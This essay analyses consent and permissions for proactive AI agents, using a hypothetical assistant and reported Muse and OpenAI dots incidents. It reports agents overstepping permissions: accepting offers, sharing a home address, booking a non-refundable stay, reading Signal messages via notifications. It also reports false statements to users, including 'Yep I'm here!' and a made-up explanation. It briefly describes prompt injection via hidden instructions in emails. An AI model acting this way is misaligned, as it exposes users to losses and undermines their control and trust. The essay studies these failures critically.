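When Tom asks to move Wednesday's meeting, the assistant can check a reply offering Friday at three against each line of the entry and send it if Ines is free. It can't cancel the dentist appointment, because the entry covers only sending an email and rules out changes to other appointments. It also can't write to a sixth client. On April 1 it has to go back to asking Ines first, even if she liked every reply it sent.

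If the permission lists addresses, the software doesn't have to determine who counts as a client. The purpose is harder to enforce. A program can block an email to the wrong address, but it can't easily detect whether the assistant opened Tom's message to reschedule a meeting or to find out how his business is doing. Enforcement therefore has to rely mainly on the limits on actions and data.

The record also needs protection from the assistant. Language models sometimes follow instructions that outsiders hide in emails or web pages, so if the model could edit the record, a message claiming that Ines had authorized cancellations might lead it to add that permission. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues propose putting their permission software in the program that surrounds the language model, where the model can't reach it directly. The same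 arrangement would suit a permission record.

Granting a permission should require stronger proof of identity than withdrawing one. An impostor who grants a permission in Ines's name could cause her to lose an appointment, while one who withdraws a permission causes the assistant to ask her a few needless questions. The assistant should therefore obey "Stop writing to my clients" through any channel, even in a voice message that may not be from her.

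### Why one accepted suggestion doesn't cover the next

Suppose Ines has no such entry, and the assistant leaves a reply to Tom in her drafts. She reads it and sends it. A developer might want the assistant to treat this as permission to send similar replies itself, since Ines evidently liked the first one.

But she agreed to the draft after reading it. Her acceptance is evidence that she likes having drafts she can check, but it gives little evidence of whether she would give up checking them. She also accepted particular words to a particular client, which doesn't establish which other messages are similar enough to be covered by that approval.

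Counting acceptances also creates permissions too easily. Suppose the assistant starts sending a category of replies by itself once Ines has accepted three drafts in a row, and she accepts 80% of them. There is about a 51% chance (0.8³) that she accepts the first three, and on average it takes about five drafts to get three acceptances in a row. Within a week or two, the assistant could be sending every reply in that category, though she would have stopped one in five. Requiring ten acceptances in a row would only delay this to about the 42nd draft on average.

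American agency law gives some support to the opposite view, because a principal who knows about an agent's past actions and doesn't object to them can widen the agent's authority. But a human secretary can usually tell which past actions resemble the new one, and knows when to check. An assistant can get the same benefit by asking about the pattern, "You've sent my last six replies about meeting times unchanged. Should I send these myself until the end of March?" If Ines agrees, she has granted a standing permission whose limits she has seen, and answered one question instead of dozens.

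### The controls in OpenAI's dots

The controls for OpenAI's dots cover many of the same points as the record above, though dots don't display their permissions as a single record. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user sets the goal, chooses which apps to connect and decides how much the dot may do alone.

A dot works under tighter limits when nobody has given it a task. It looks for ways to help by reading the user's connected apps with read-only tools, which OpenAI calls proactive research (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). A read-only calendar tool could find the clash between Tom's meeting and Ines's dentist appointment but couldn't cancel either, even if the model predicted with high confidence that she would want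 it to. Read-only access is a strong safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

It doesn't protect Ines from unwanted reading, however. A dot asks for access to tools as tasks require them, which gives the user a concrete reason for each request, and Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying. But the access continues after the task is done, so if Ines connects her email to let the dot find one invoice, it can go on reading the mailbox in the background. OpenAI explains that a dot also starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, so it may use things she told an ordinary chatbot before dots existed.

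A user can start an agent of this kind with very little effort. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes clicking the dots tab in the ChatGPT app on a whim, going through a short setup and then receiving observations without entering anything else. Ortiz was delighted with them, but a less enthusiastic user who set up a dot the same way would have given the same consent, with an equally vague idea of what the dot would look at.

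Actions that affect other people or spend money often need a separate approval, which is express consent to that one action. Reynar writes that an early tester's dot found that the tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Ortiz reports that US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus can now use a feature called Wallet to complete purchases in ChatGPT with their approval.

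Users can also write standing instructions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) presents Custom Rules as a way to set preferences about the actions a dot takes. Ines could, for example, make rules that allow her dot to offer clients a free afternoon but forbid it from ever changing a medical appointment. OpenAI also uses a separate automated check to review actions before dots take them.

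Saved logins, which OpenAI added on December 2, are harder to classify. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the website's session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the AI model never sees the password. That protects the password but doesn't limit what the dot can do on the site. Suppose Ines lets her dot sign in to the clinic's website to check the time of her appointment. Most websites have no read-only login, so the dot also gets the access it would need to cancel the appointment, though other rules may still stop it. Her express consent to one sign-in has become close to a standing permission, possibly without her noticing.

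The main controls obtain different kinds of consent:

| Control | What the user does | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Connected app | Allows access when a task needs it | Express consent for the task, then standing permission for background reading |
| Custom Rule | Sets a preference in advance | Standing permission or standing refusal |
| Approval of an email, refund request or purchase | Approves the step | Express consent to that step |
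| Saved login | Approves one sign-in | Express consent to the sign-in, then continuing access |
| Pause | Stops the dot | Temporary withdrawal |
| Availability by default at work | Nothing, unless the administrator opts out | Presumed consent by the organization |

The last row has changed since the launch. OpenAI kept dots off by default for Enterprise customers in September, then switched to the current opt-out system on November 18. Ortiz dates the switch to January 13, but on December 2 OpenAI described dots as already enabled by default. Under the opt-out system, an administrator who never saw the notice has accepted a proactive agent on behalf of everyone in the company. Each employee still has to create a dot before one can read their mail.

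OpenAI has been more cautious with some other features. Computer History records a person's interactions with selected apps on a Mac. When OpenAI added it, an administrator of a Business workspace had to enable it, and then each member had to opt in. Members can also choose which apps it covers, and inspect or delete what it has recorded. OpenAI had earlier required an opt-in for Pulse's background reading.

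Workplaces also add a second person to the permission record. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* separates app access, which determines who may use a connected app, from app permissions, which determine when ChatGPT asks before using it. If Ines took a job at a large firm, her employer could rule out an app even if she would have allowed it. But her employer's permission should not replace hers, because permission to connect the company calendar doesn't show that she wants an agent rearranging her afternoon.

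Meta gives sending an email and buying something as examples of steps that Muse must check with the user. Both actions affect the outside world, and neither example covers reading, although the complaints Reuters reported included intrusions into private messages.

### Prompts nobody reads, permissions nobody remembers

People stop reading the questions when an agent asks about every step, even though this approach gives them the most control in theory. Asking once for broad permission avoids that problem, but people forget what they have allowed. Phone makers have tried both approaches, and researchers have measured some of the results.

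Early Android phones showed a list of permissions when a user installed an app, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, which suggests that few users gave informed consent when they accepted the list.

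A permission that someone grants at installation also covers uses they don't foresee. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) had 36 people use modified phones that recorded when apps used protected data. When they were shown examples afterward, at least 80% would have preferred to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests.

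Phone systems have mostly moved from asking for permission at installation to asking when an app first needs something, such as the user's location. Wu and colleagues argue that neither method suits AI agents well. At installation, nobody knows which data an agent will need, because it works out its plan as it goes. Asking as each need arises works on a phone because an app needs only a handful of things, but an agent may need many for a single request. To book a flight, it might need a name, a date of birth, travel dates and a credit card.

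People do heed some warnings, though. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million browser security warnings in *Alice in Warningland*. Firefox users continued past only about 10% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites, whereas Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about insecure connections. A prompt can work if people have reason to take it seriously, so an assistant should save its prompts for steps that matter.

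A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose Ines's assistant takes 40 steps a day, and one step a week would do her real harm. If it asks about every step and she reads 17% of the prompts, she catches about one harmful step in six. Now suppose it asks only about the four steps a day that it considers most serious. It fails to ask about a fifth of the harmful steps, but Ines has a tenth as many prompts to read and reads half of them, so she catches 40% of the harmful steps (0.8 × 0.5). The 50% is a guess. If she still read only 17% of the prompts, she would catch about 14% of the harmful steps, slightly fewer than before. Developers could measure how carefully people read by occasionally inserting a harmless test prompt that a careful reader would refuse.

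In 2025, OpenAI took the selective approach with ChatGPT agent, designing it to ask permission before "actions of consequence." Users can predict a fixed list of serious actions more easily than a model's estimate of seriousness, but the list will miss unusual cases. For Ines, declining a routine meeting may be trivial, while declining one with the planning committee could lose her a contract.

Fewer prompts mean more standing permissions, and people lose track of those. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015) gave 23 people an app for managing the permissions on their phones. After a week, the researchers started sending them messages about how often other apps had used sensitive data. The messages gave participants a reason to look at permissions they had been able to change all week. Of the participants, 95% reviewed their permissions in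 response, and 58% of those restricted some of them further.

The results support expiry dates and reminders, at least for permissions that carry some risk. Recent versions of Android remove permissions from apps that a person hasn't used for a few months. That rule wouldn't help much with a proactive agent, which uses its access whether or not the person does anything. A better trigger might be the time since Ines last looked at the permission or accepted anything that came from it. If a dot has read her email for three months without producing a suggestion she wanted, it should ask whether to continue.

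OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps needed for the current task, review app permissions regularly and avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything." This advice is sound but hard to follow with a proactive agent. A dot has no current task when it looks for ways to help, and connecting more apps lets it find more.

### Predicting what a user would allow

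Wu and colleagues try to avoid prompt fatigue with software that learns a person's permission choices and makes later ones automatically. They recruited 205 participants through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers, and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Participants read short scenarios about subjects such as health, finance and entertainment, and chose which data the assistant could share. The researchers warned them that the tools receiving the data might be malicious or collect more than they needed.

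Participants often gave too much access or too little. Their choices depended on the context, the type of data and how much they cared about privacy. A participant's choices tended to be consistent within a context and often resembled other participants' choices. Participants were less willing to have their permissions enforced automatically when the agent made mistakes.

The researchers used these regularities in two ways. They gave a language model examples of a person's earlier decisions and had it predict the next one. They also used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's decisions from those of people who have made similar choices, as online shops do to recommend products. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any history from the person, and decisions from one to four earlier requests raised this by 10.8%. Accuracy rose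 to 94.4% when the system made only the predictions it was most confident about, but this left other decisions unmade.

These results are better than guessing, but not good enough to replace the user. The system's precision was 92.8% and its recall 85.2%. If a positive prediction means permission to share, the three figures imply that participants allowed sharing in about 70% of cases, so a rule that always shared would have been right about that often. They also imply that the system would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where the participant refused. Even at 94.4% accuracy, an agent that made 50 such decisions a day would get nearly three wrong.

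Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues had reported higher accuracy for phones in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017). They studied 131 people and predicted 96.8% of their decisions, with about a quarter as many errors as the phones' existing system. But phones have a short, fixed list of permissions, while Wu and colleagues' system has to handle new types of data, which is closer to what an agent would have to do.

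Participants in Wu and colleagues' study made choices about hypothetical scenarios, and they may be more or less careful with their own bank statements. Many of them gave too much access, so a system that copied their choices perfectly would repeat those mistakes. The study covers only access to data, so it provides no evidence on whether software can predict whether someone would let an agent send an email or cancel an appointment.

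Even a perfect prediction of what Ines would allow isn't permission, because she hasn't done anything to give it. A prediction based on her own history is hypothetical consent, while one based on the choices of similar users (collaborative filtering) is closer to presumed consent.

Wu and colleagues could reply that Ines did act, by turning the system on and teaching it her preferences. People often delegate decisions to assistants they can't fully predict, and she may sensibly prefer a few errors to 50 prompts a day. This is a good argument for letting the assistant act on its predictions within a permission she has granted. She might allow it to share her dietary requirements and arrival times with restaurants whenever it is confident she would agree. Her permission sets the limits, and the assistant uses its predictions only to decide when to act within them. But if she switches on "automatic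 permissions" for everything, she can't know what she has allowed, and that one click shouldn't authorize the assistant to send her medical history to a travel agency.

Outside those limits, predicting Ines's answer can still reduce the number of prompts. If the system predicts a refusal, it can drop the idea without asking her. If it predicts a yes, it can put the request near the top of a list or combine it with similar ones in a single proposal. Ines misses some help if a predicted refusal is wrong, and reads one more line if a predicted yes is wrong.

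### Rules that developers write for their models

No record covers every situation, and the model still has to interpret its instructions, so developers also publish rules about how much initiative their models should take.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, the model and the user should agree on a scope of autonomy before a long or high-stakes task. The scope covers which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how much time and money it may use, and when it must stop to ask. A product's settings can also define the scope. The model must keep to the scope until the user changes it, and the scope should include a time at which work stops unless someone renews it.

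Another part of the *Model Spec* covers side effects, which range from leaving a temporary file behind to deleting data, spending money or writing to other people. OpenAI wants its models to minimize side effects, tell the user about them, and favor steps that are easy to reverse. If Ines tells her assistant to accept Tom's Thursday slot, canceling the dentist appointment is one such side effect.

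In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic relies more on judgment. It wants its Claude models to read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Suppose Ines writes, "Tell Tom Thursday at three is fine," but has a dentist appointment then. An assistant that sends the message without mentioning the appointment reads her too literally, while one that cancels the appointment reads her too liberally. The assistant should point out the clash and, if she still wants Thursday, let her decide what to do about the appointment.

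Anthropic also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Similarly, under American law, an agent's authority ends when the agent predicts that the person they act for would refuse. If a second AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Otherwise, when several agents share the work, each could vouch for a permission that nobody had given.

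These documents guide training and don't guarantee behavior. In Oh and colleagues' simulations, Claude Opus 5 went as far as the user preferred in only about half of cases, although Anthropic's rules clearly favor staying within what the user has authorized. By contrast, a read-only tool can't write to a calendar even if the model misreads its instructions. The written rules are most useful for what software can't easily check, such as whether Ines would want to hear about a side effect before it happens.

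### Withdrawing permission

A user who changes her mind may want to stop everything or only one kind of action. OpenAI lets users pause a dot at any time, and Ortiz reports that a new activity view lets them stop or redirect individual tasks. A pause is useful in an emergency but is a poor way to adjust permissions, because Ines would also lose the help she likes. To stop only the messages to clients, she would have to change a rule or disconnect her email.

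Withdrawing permission also has to stop work that is already under way. Suppose the assistant checks the record at 10:00, prepares an email offer to Tom, and schedules it for 10:30. Ines withdraws the permission at 10:15. If the assistant doesn't check the record again, the email will still go out. It should check again immediately before each action, and cancel any scheduled messages and background searches that depended on that permission.

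A saved login can let a dot keep its access to a website after the user no longer wants it to. The user grants that access with a single approval, but to end it early, they have to know that the session is still open and clear the cookies. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to the use of personal data to be as easy as giving it. Saved logins would better meet that standard if the approval message became a list of open sessions, with a button beside each one to end it.

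Disconnecting an app doesn't make an agent forget what it has read there. If Ines disconnects her email, the assistant may still remember that Tom is short of money, and use this when it suggests what to charge him. The assistant should tell her what it has kept and ask whether to delete it. She may want to keep some of it, such as Tom's new phone number, so deleting everything automatically could go against her wishes. Until she decides, the assistant should stop using what it has kept.

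## Cases in which the agent got its user's wishes wrong

Suppose Ines complains that her assistant canceled her dental appointment. The assistant may have been wrong that she needed to cancel, because Tom would happily have met on Friday. It may have been right about the need but exceeded its permission. It may have confused her with her partner, who wanted to cancel an appointment. Or it may have acted too soon, an hour before she would have called the clinic herself. These mistakes need different fixes. Improving the assistant's guesses about needs, for example, won't help a user whose complaint is about permission.

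Meta's Muse was involved in several widely reported cases within ten weeks of its launch in September 2026. In some, the user and the company still disagree about which kind of mistake Muse made, or whether it made one.

### Two older systems

The Office Assistant mostly misjudged whether users needed help, for example when it offered to help practiced letter writers. It was on by default, so users hadn't asked for it. But it could only offer help, so users could dismiss a wrong guess in a few seconds.

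Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had for some time told users about its "hunches," which are guesses based on a household's routine, such as that someone had left the living room light on at bedtime. In January 2021, Amazon began letting users choose to have Alexa act on these hunches without asking, such as by turning off the light. Users who chose this gave standing permission for a class of small actions.

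An agent that controls a home's lights can easily get the timing wrong. If Ines is reading quietly at midnight, it may infer that everyone is asleep and turn off her light. She notices immediately and can turn it back on with a few words, and nobody outside the house is affected. Muse, however, can write to strangers from its user's account, and the user may not find out until hours later.

### The keyboard sale

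In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, put the AI agent Muse in charge of selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He was testing whether the agent could spare him some bargaining, according to Grantham-Philips (2026) in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Muse accepted an offer that Robb considered too low, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup.

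Robb said he learned of this late that night, when Muse sent him an account of the evening. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from a screenshot he posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. At 9:27, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't available, and nobody came down. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse also sent an apology from Robb's account and offered to try again another day. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, the buyer had driven half an hour. Robb told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking with him.

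David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs who works on Muse, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that Meta had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) concluded at the time that the screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authority it already had.

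In October, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) added that Robb had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location when he asked it to handle inquiries. He had also chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply without asking each time. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed Muse would ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. These details come from Robb himself and weaken his original complaint, so there is little reason to doubt them.

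Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls." Robb objected that one standing permission had let the agent share his address and arrange for a stranger to visit. Both can be right, since the settings may have worked as designed while allowing more than Robb thought he had agreed to.

It helps to take Muse's actions one at a time:

| What Muse did | What Robb had allowed |
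|---|---|
| Answered questions about the keyboard | He had asked for this |
| Gave out the address | He had supplied it as the pickup location, and "Allow Always" covered the template, but he expected to approve any visit |
| Accepted the offer | He expected Muse to ask first |
| Agreed to a pickup | He expected Muse to ask first |
| Wrote that he was there | The setting let Muse send the message, but the message was false |
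| Apologized and offered another day | The setting let Muse send this too, but he hadn't agreed to another visit |

A Marketplace message can answer a question, close a sale or make an appointment. The setting did not distinguish between these actions because they all go through the same channel. Veronica Rivera, a Georgia Tech researcher whom Grantham-Philips interviewed, compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. Robb had asked Muse to handle inquiries, but the access he gave it also let it make appointments.

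If consent has to be informed, Robb consented to the replies but not to the visit, because he didn't know that permission to reply included permission to arrange a visit. Under American agency law the answer is more mixed, because it depends on what an agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. Suppose Robb had asked a friend to handle inquiries and told her where buyers could collect the keyboard. She might reasonably have given the address to a serious buyer, but she would have called Robb before agreeing to a time, because she wouldn't have known whether he would be home.

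The timing of the sale was also a problem. Even if Robb had clearly authorized pickups, someone had to be there to hand over the keyboard. If Muse had asked first, it could have checked whether Robb was free, and he could have rejected the price.

The main open question is whether an ordinary user would have understood the prompt that Robb accepted. According to Robb, Meta plans to make the prompt clearer, which suggests that the company thought it could be better even though it found no breach. Clearer wording would help, but a separate approval for appointments would help more, because a user could then let Muse answer questions without also letting it invite people over.

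### The columnist's messages

Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, had been discussing the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent him a fairly relevant notification, which suggested that the conversation would make a good column and offered to put together research. Muse also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

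Aten hadn't asked for any of this. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes him as saying that he never gave Muse permission to read his messages and remembers explicitly choosing not to. When he questioned the agent, it also gave a false explanation, which TechRadar calls a lie. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, calls it a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up, and says that Muse had at first claimed to have read Aten's notifications. Whether the agent meant to deceive him is separate from whether it had access, and its false explanation is not evidence either way about what he had allowed.

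In the TechCrunch report that Reece quotes, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, makes clear that the company doesn't believe Muse read the messages without Aten's consent.

Reece, a Mac developer, tested part of this. He added code to his own app that tried to open the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. Like Muse, his app runs outside the "sandbox," which restricts many Mac apps to their own files. The operating system still blocked it because he hadn't granted the app Full Disk Access. He then tried to reach the database through Terminal, which might already have that access, but the system asked him to confirm. He thinks Aten would have noticed that prompt. Reece concluded that Muse almost certainly doesn't read the Messages database without permission.

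His tests cover only that database, but an app can also get a message's text from the screen. In November, Reuters worked with staff at Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, to test how Muse might reach Signal messages. On a Mac, Muse used the accessibility and screenshot tools, which permissions granted during setup allowed it to do. Apple offers the accessibility settings to help people with disabilities use their computers.

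Meta answered that users control this access. Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, quotes the company as explaining that a Mac user must first click to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm and turn them on in a settings screen. Requiring two confirmations makes it unlikely that someone would grant the access by accident, but it doesn't ensure that they understand what the access includes. A user might allow screen recording so that Muse could fill out a form in the browser, without realizing that it could also read any conversation open beside the form.

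This suggests how Aten and Meta could both be telling the truth. He may have refused Muse access to his messages but separately granted a permission that let it see them. Or he may have allowed the access and forgotten, as people often do with permissions on their phones. Reece doubts that anyone can easily establish what went wrong. Apple changed its operating system in the week of November 18 to give people more control over how agents use their data, and Reuters reports that this followed Aten's accusation. The change shows that the existing controls could be improved, but it doesn't establish what happened on Aten's computer.

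If Aten is right about his choices, Muse identified a real need, found the right person and picked a good moment, and its only failure was exceeding its permission. None of the tests of how well assistants infer intent would have counted the suggestion as an error. Aten learned that Muse had read the messages only because it then made a suggestion, so he would not have known to complain if it had found nothing to suggest.

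### A reminder about Signal

Reuters had tested Signal because of a post by a Meta employee. She was using Muse on her personal phone when it reminded her to reply to a message from her sister. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote. She added that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked.

Her post was one of more than two dozen internal posts about undesired actions that Reuters reviewed for its November 18 report. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team that builds Muse. A colleague who replied to her had received unrequested messages about apps he hadn't connected, and had discovered that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

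Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. But a phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and an app with access to notifications can read the displayed text. Muse could therefore read messages without breaking Signal's encryption or connecting to Signal.

The tests confirmed that this route worked on an Android phone, where Muse bypassed the Connector, Meta's own tool for linking apps, and retrieved Signal messages through its access to notifications. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Because the testers had prompted Muse to read the messages, the tests don't show how often it does so unasked. They do make the employee's account plausible, though, and Reuters concluded that the problem was ongoing and could be affecting others.

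Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents." He said Muse has to see and interact with people's computers to work for them, and that it can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. A spokesperson also told Ma that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that the option isn't specific to Muse.

This conflicts with the colleague's statement that the permission was on by default. One possible explanation is that Muse requests notification access during setup, and people who tap through the screens grant it without noticing what it covers. Or the default may differ between versions, since the spokesperson said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Meta could resolve this by publishing the setup screens and default settings for each version.

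Even if every user taps "allow," permission to read notifications doesn't match how most people think about access, because it is in effect permission to read part of every app that sends them. An employee who didn't see Signal in her list of connected apps would reasonably conclude that Muse couldn't read her Signal messages. A record organized by app would falsely reassure her unless it marked each app that could be read through notifications.

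*‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) describes another post, in which an employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. This is more serious than reading a message and mentioning it to the user. Meta says Muse checks with the user before buying anything, so either that safeguard failed or the employee had done something that Muse treated as approval. In its general reply about isolated incidents, Meta didn't say which had happened. A request to "find me somewhere for the weekend" could lead to such a dispute, because it asks for a search but might be read as asking for a booking. The user may bear the loss either way, because Muse's terms of service hold users responsible for the agent's actions, according to Reuters.

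### Bank balances and a coffee table

Another employee used Muse for weather and tide information when he went fishing. In early November, it sent an extra message in one of these chats, beginning "BTW, two bank updates." It then gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared it was sending him someone else's information.

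His colleagues had similar experiences. Muse sent them messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. It offered to message a seller about a coffee table, but the employee who received the offer said this was "not my conversation." Some of the colleagues wondered whether the system was mixing up accounts.

Meta says the model invented much of this. A member of its Superintelligence team told the feedback group that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to be hallucinating messages in response. He wrote that these messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as finances and security, and had included updates on people's Bitcoin balances. Roberts told Reuters that many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them.

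Reuters couldn't establish whether the information was invented or belonged to other users. Ma's article states that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations," but doesn't identify who confirmed this, so Reuters' account is safer to rely on.

The exact amounts don't help much in telling a leak from an invention, because a language model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round number. The explanation does fit the pattern of the posts. A model prompted to produce a message without relevant material will sometimes make things up, and similar subjects will then turn up in the chats of unrelated people. If there was a leak, the coffee table conversation, for instance, should exist in some other user's history. Meta could search its records for matching conversations and report how many it found, ideally with an outside auditor checking the search.

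The kind of failure depends on whether the balances were real or invented, though the message would look the same to the employee who received it. If Muse invented them, it misjudged what the user needed, since a person asking about tides had no use for imaginary bank updates. The fix would be to remove the pressure to start conversations and make it easier for the agent to stay silent. If the balances were real, Muse sent them to the wrong person, and Meta would have to fix the way it separates users' data and notify the people whose balances it had disclosed.

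The engagement prompts also help explain why Muse didn't stay silent. An instruction to keep users engaged gives the agent a reason to speak even when it has nothing useful to offer. A developer may want to include such an instruction because it brings people back to the app. Reuters reports that about a quarter of people with Muse accounts return each day, though that figure doesn't measure how much the prompts contributed.

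### How much the cases show about frequency

The same number of news stories about Muse overstepping could result from rates of overstepping that differ by a factor of 100. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. If every download had led to an account and a quarter of the account holders used it each day, it would have had 2.5 million daily users. If it seriously overstepped once in every 100,000 days of use and one such incident in 100 became public, people would hear of a new case about every four days. The same would be true if it overstepped once in every 10 million days of use and every incident became public.

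The internal posts have the same limitation. A group for reporting problems naturally contains few posts about days when nothing went wrong, and Reuters was looking for undesired actions. Employees may encounter faults in test versions that never reach the public. They also know the product better than most customers and may recognize a fault that a customer would ignore.

Published complaints are also an unreliable way to compare companies. Meta promoted Muse heavily to the more than 3.6 billion users of its other services, while OpenAI at first limited dots on personal accounts to ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Muse would probably receive more published complaints even if the two agents made mistakes at the same rate.

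Calling the incidents "isolated" is also a claim about how often they happen, and it needs the same evidence as calling them common. Meta is much better placed than its users to supply that evidence, because it can count the actions Muse took and the complaints Meta received.

A single case can still be informative when the cause is a setting. Everyone who chooses "Allow Always" under the same conditions gives Muse the same authority over Marketplace messages, whether or not a buyer turns up. If the controls worked as designed, as Meta says in its defense, Robb's case is more representative of what other sellers face than it would be if a rare malfunction had made Muse ignore his settings. The route through Android notifications is similar, since it depends on a permission that many users may have granted. Invented bank balances are different because a model produces them unpredictably, so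 finding out how often it happens requires a count.

In Oh and colleagues' simulations, agents went as far as the user preferred in about half of cases at best. The rest weren't necessarily all oversteps, because an agent that stopped too early also missed the user's preference. The scenarios were also designed to test differences in how much people delegate, so they offer more chances for such mistakes than an ordinary week would. The result therefore doesn't predict how often an agent will send an unwanted email.

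Detecting rare failures also requires large tests. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without overstepping, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its true rate of overstepping is at most about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, an agent that sends ten messages a day could send an unwanted one about every ten days. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including vague instructions and permissions that users granted months earlier.

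A developer could get better figures on how often its agent gets users' wishes wrong by taking a random sample of what the agent did without a request and asking users which of those actions they would have refused. Researchers did much the same with data requests on Android phones. The sample should include the times the agent read something and then stayed silent, because users can't complain about reading they never discover. The developer should report reading, suggestions and outside actions separately, because thousands of harmless suggestions could otherwise make a handful of unauthorized bookings look negligible.

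## Showing people what the agent did and why

When Ines asks her assistant to write to Tom, she knows to look for the email. If the assistant writes to him without being asked, she has no reason to check her sent mail, and she may first hear about Friday's meeting when Tom thanks her for it. Until then she can't correct the message, withdraw the permission behind it or ratify it. Robb says he was in this position on the evening of the keyboard sale.

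### What an account should contain

Suppose the assistant sends Tom the Friday offer under the permission Ines granted in January. A full account of what it did could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Tom's email of Monday, 10:38, asking to move Wednesday's meeting to Thursday at three |
| Data read | That email, and this week's free and busy times in your calendar |
| Inferred intent | You want to meet Tom this week and keep your Thursday appointment (a guess) |
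| Action | Sent Tom an email at 10:42 offering Friday at three; he hasn't replied |
| Permission | Your entry of January 12 on rescheduling, which expires on March 31 |
| How to reverse it | Send Tom a second email withdrawing the offer; the assistant can't take back the first |

Each part of the explanation helps Ines find a different kind of mistake. She could see from the trigger that the assistant had reacted to a message meant for her partner, and from the data line that it had opened Tom's unpaid invoices to answer a question about a meeting time. If she would gladly have skipped the appointment, she could see from the inferred intent that the assistant had misread what she wanted.

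People seem to find it especially useful to see an agent's assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the agent compared the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family, and only two participants noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. In the second, one display listed the agent's assumptions separately, and several participants praised the list or used it to find errors.

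Six lines are too many for a phone notification. Ines could first see "Offered Tom Friday at three because he asked to move Wednesday. He hasn't replied," with the rest one tap away. Yocco's *Designing For Agentic AI*, a guide for interface designers, recommends explanations of the form "Because you said X, I did Y." Ines can easily check such an explanation if she really said X. If the assistant only noticed that she tends to answer clients the same day, it should present this as its own inference so that she doesn't mistake a guess for an instruction.

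### Before, during and after the action

A preview describes an action before it happens. In Yocco's example, an airline cancels a flight, and the agent lists its plan to rebook the traveler, notify the hotel and email the new itinerary. The traveler can approve the plan, edit it or handle the problem personally. Yocco considers a preview essential for actions that are irreversible, spend money or share information with others. Editing matters because Ines may agree to Friday but prefer four o'clock. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked them to approve or reject a step.

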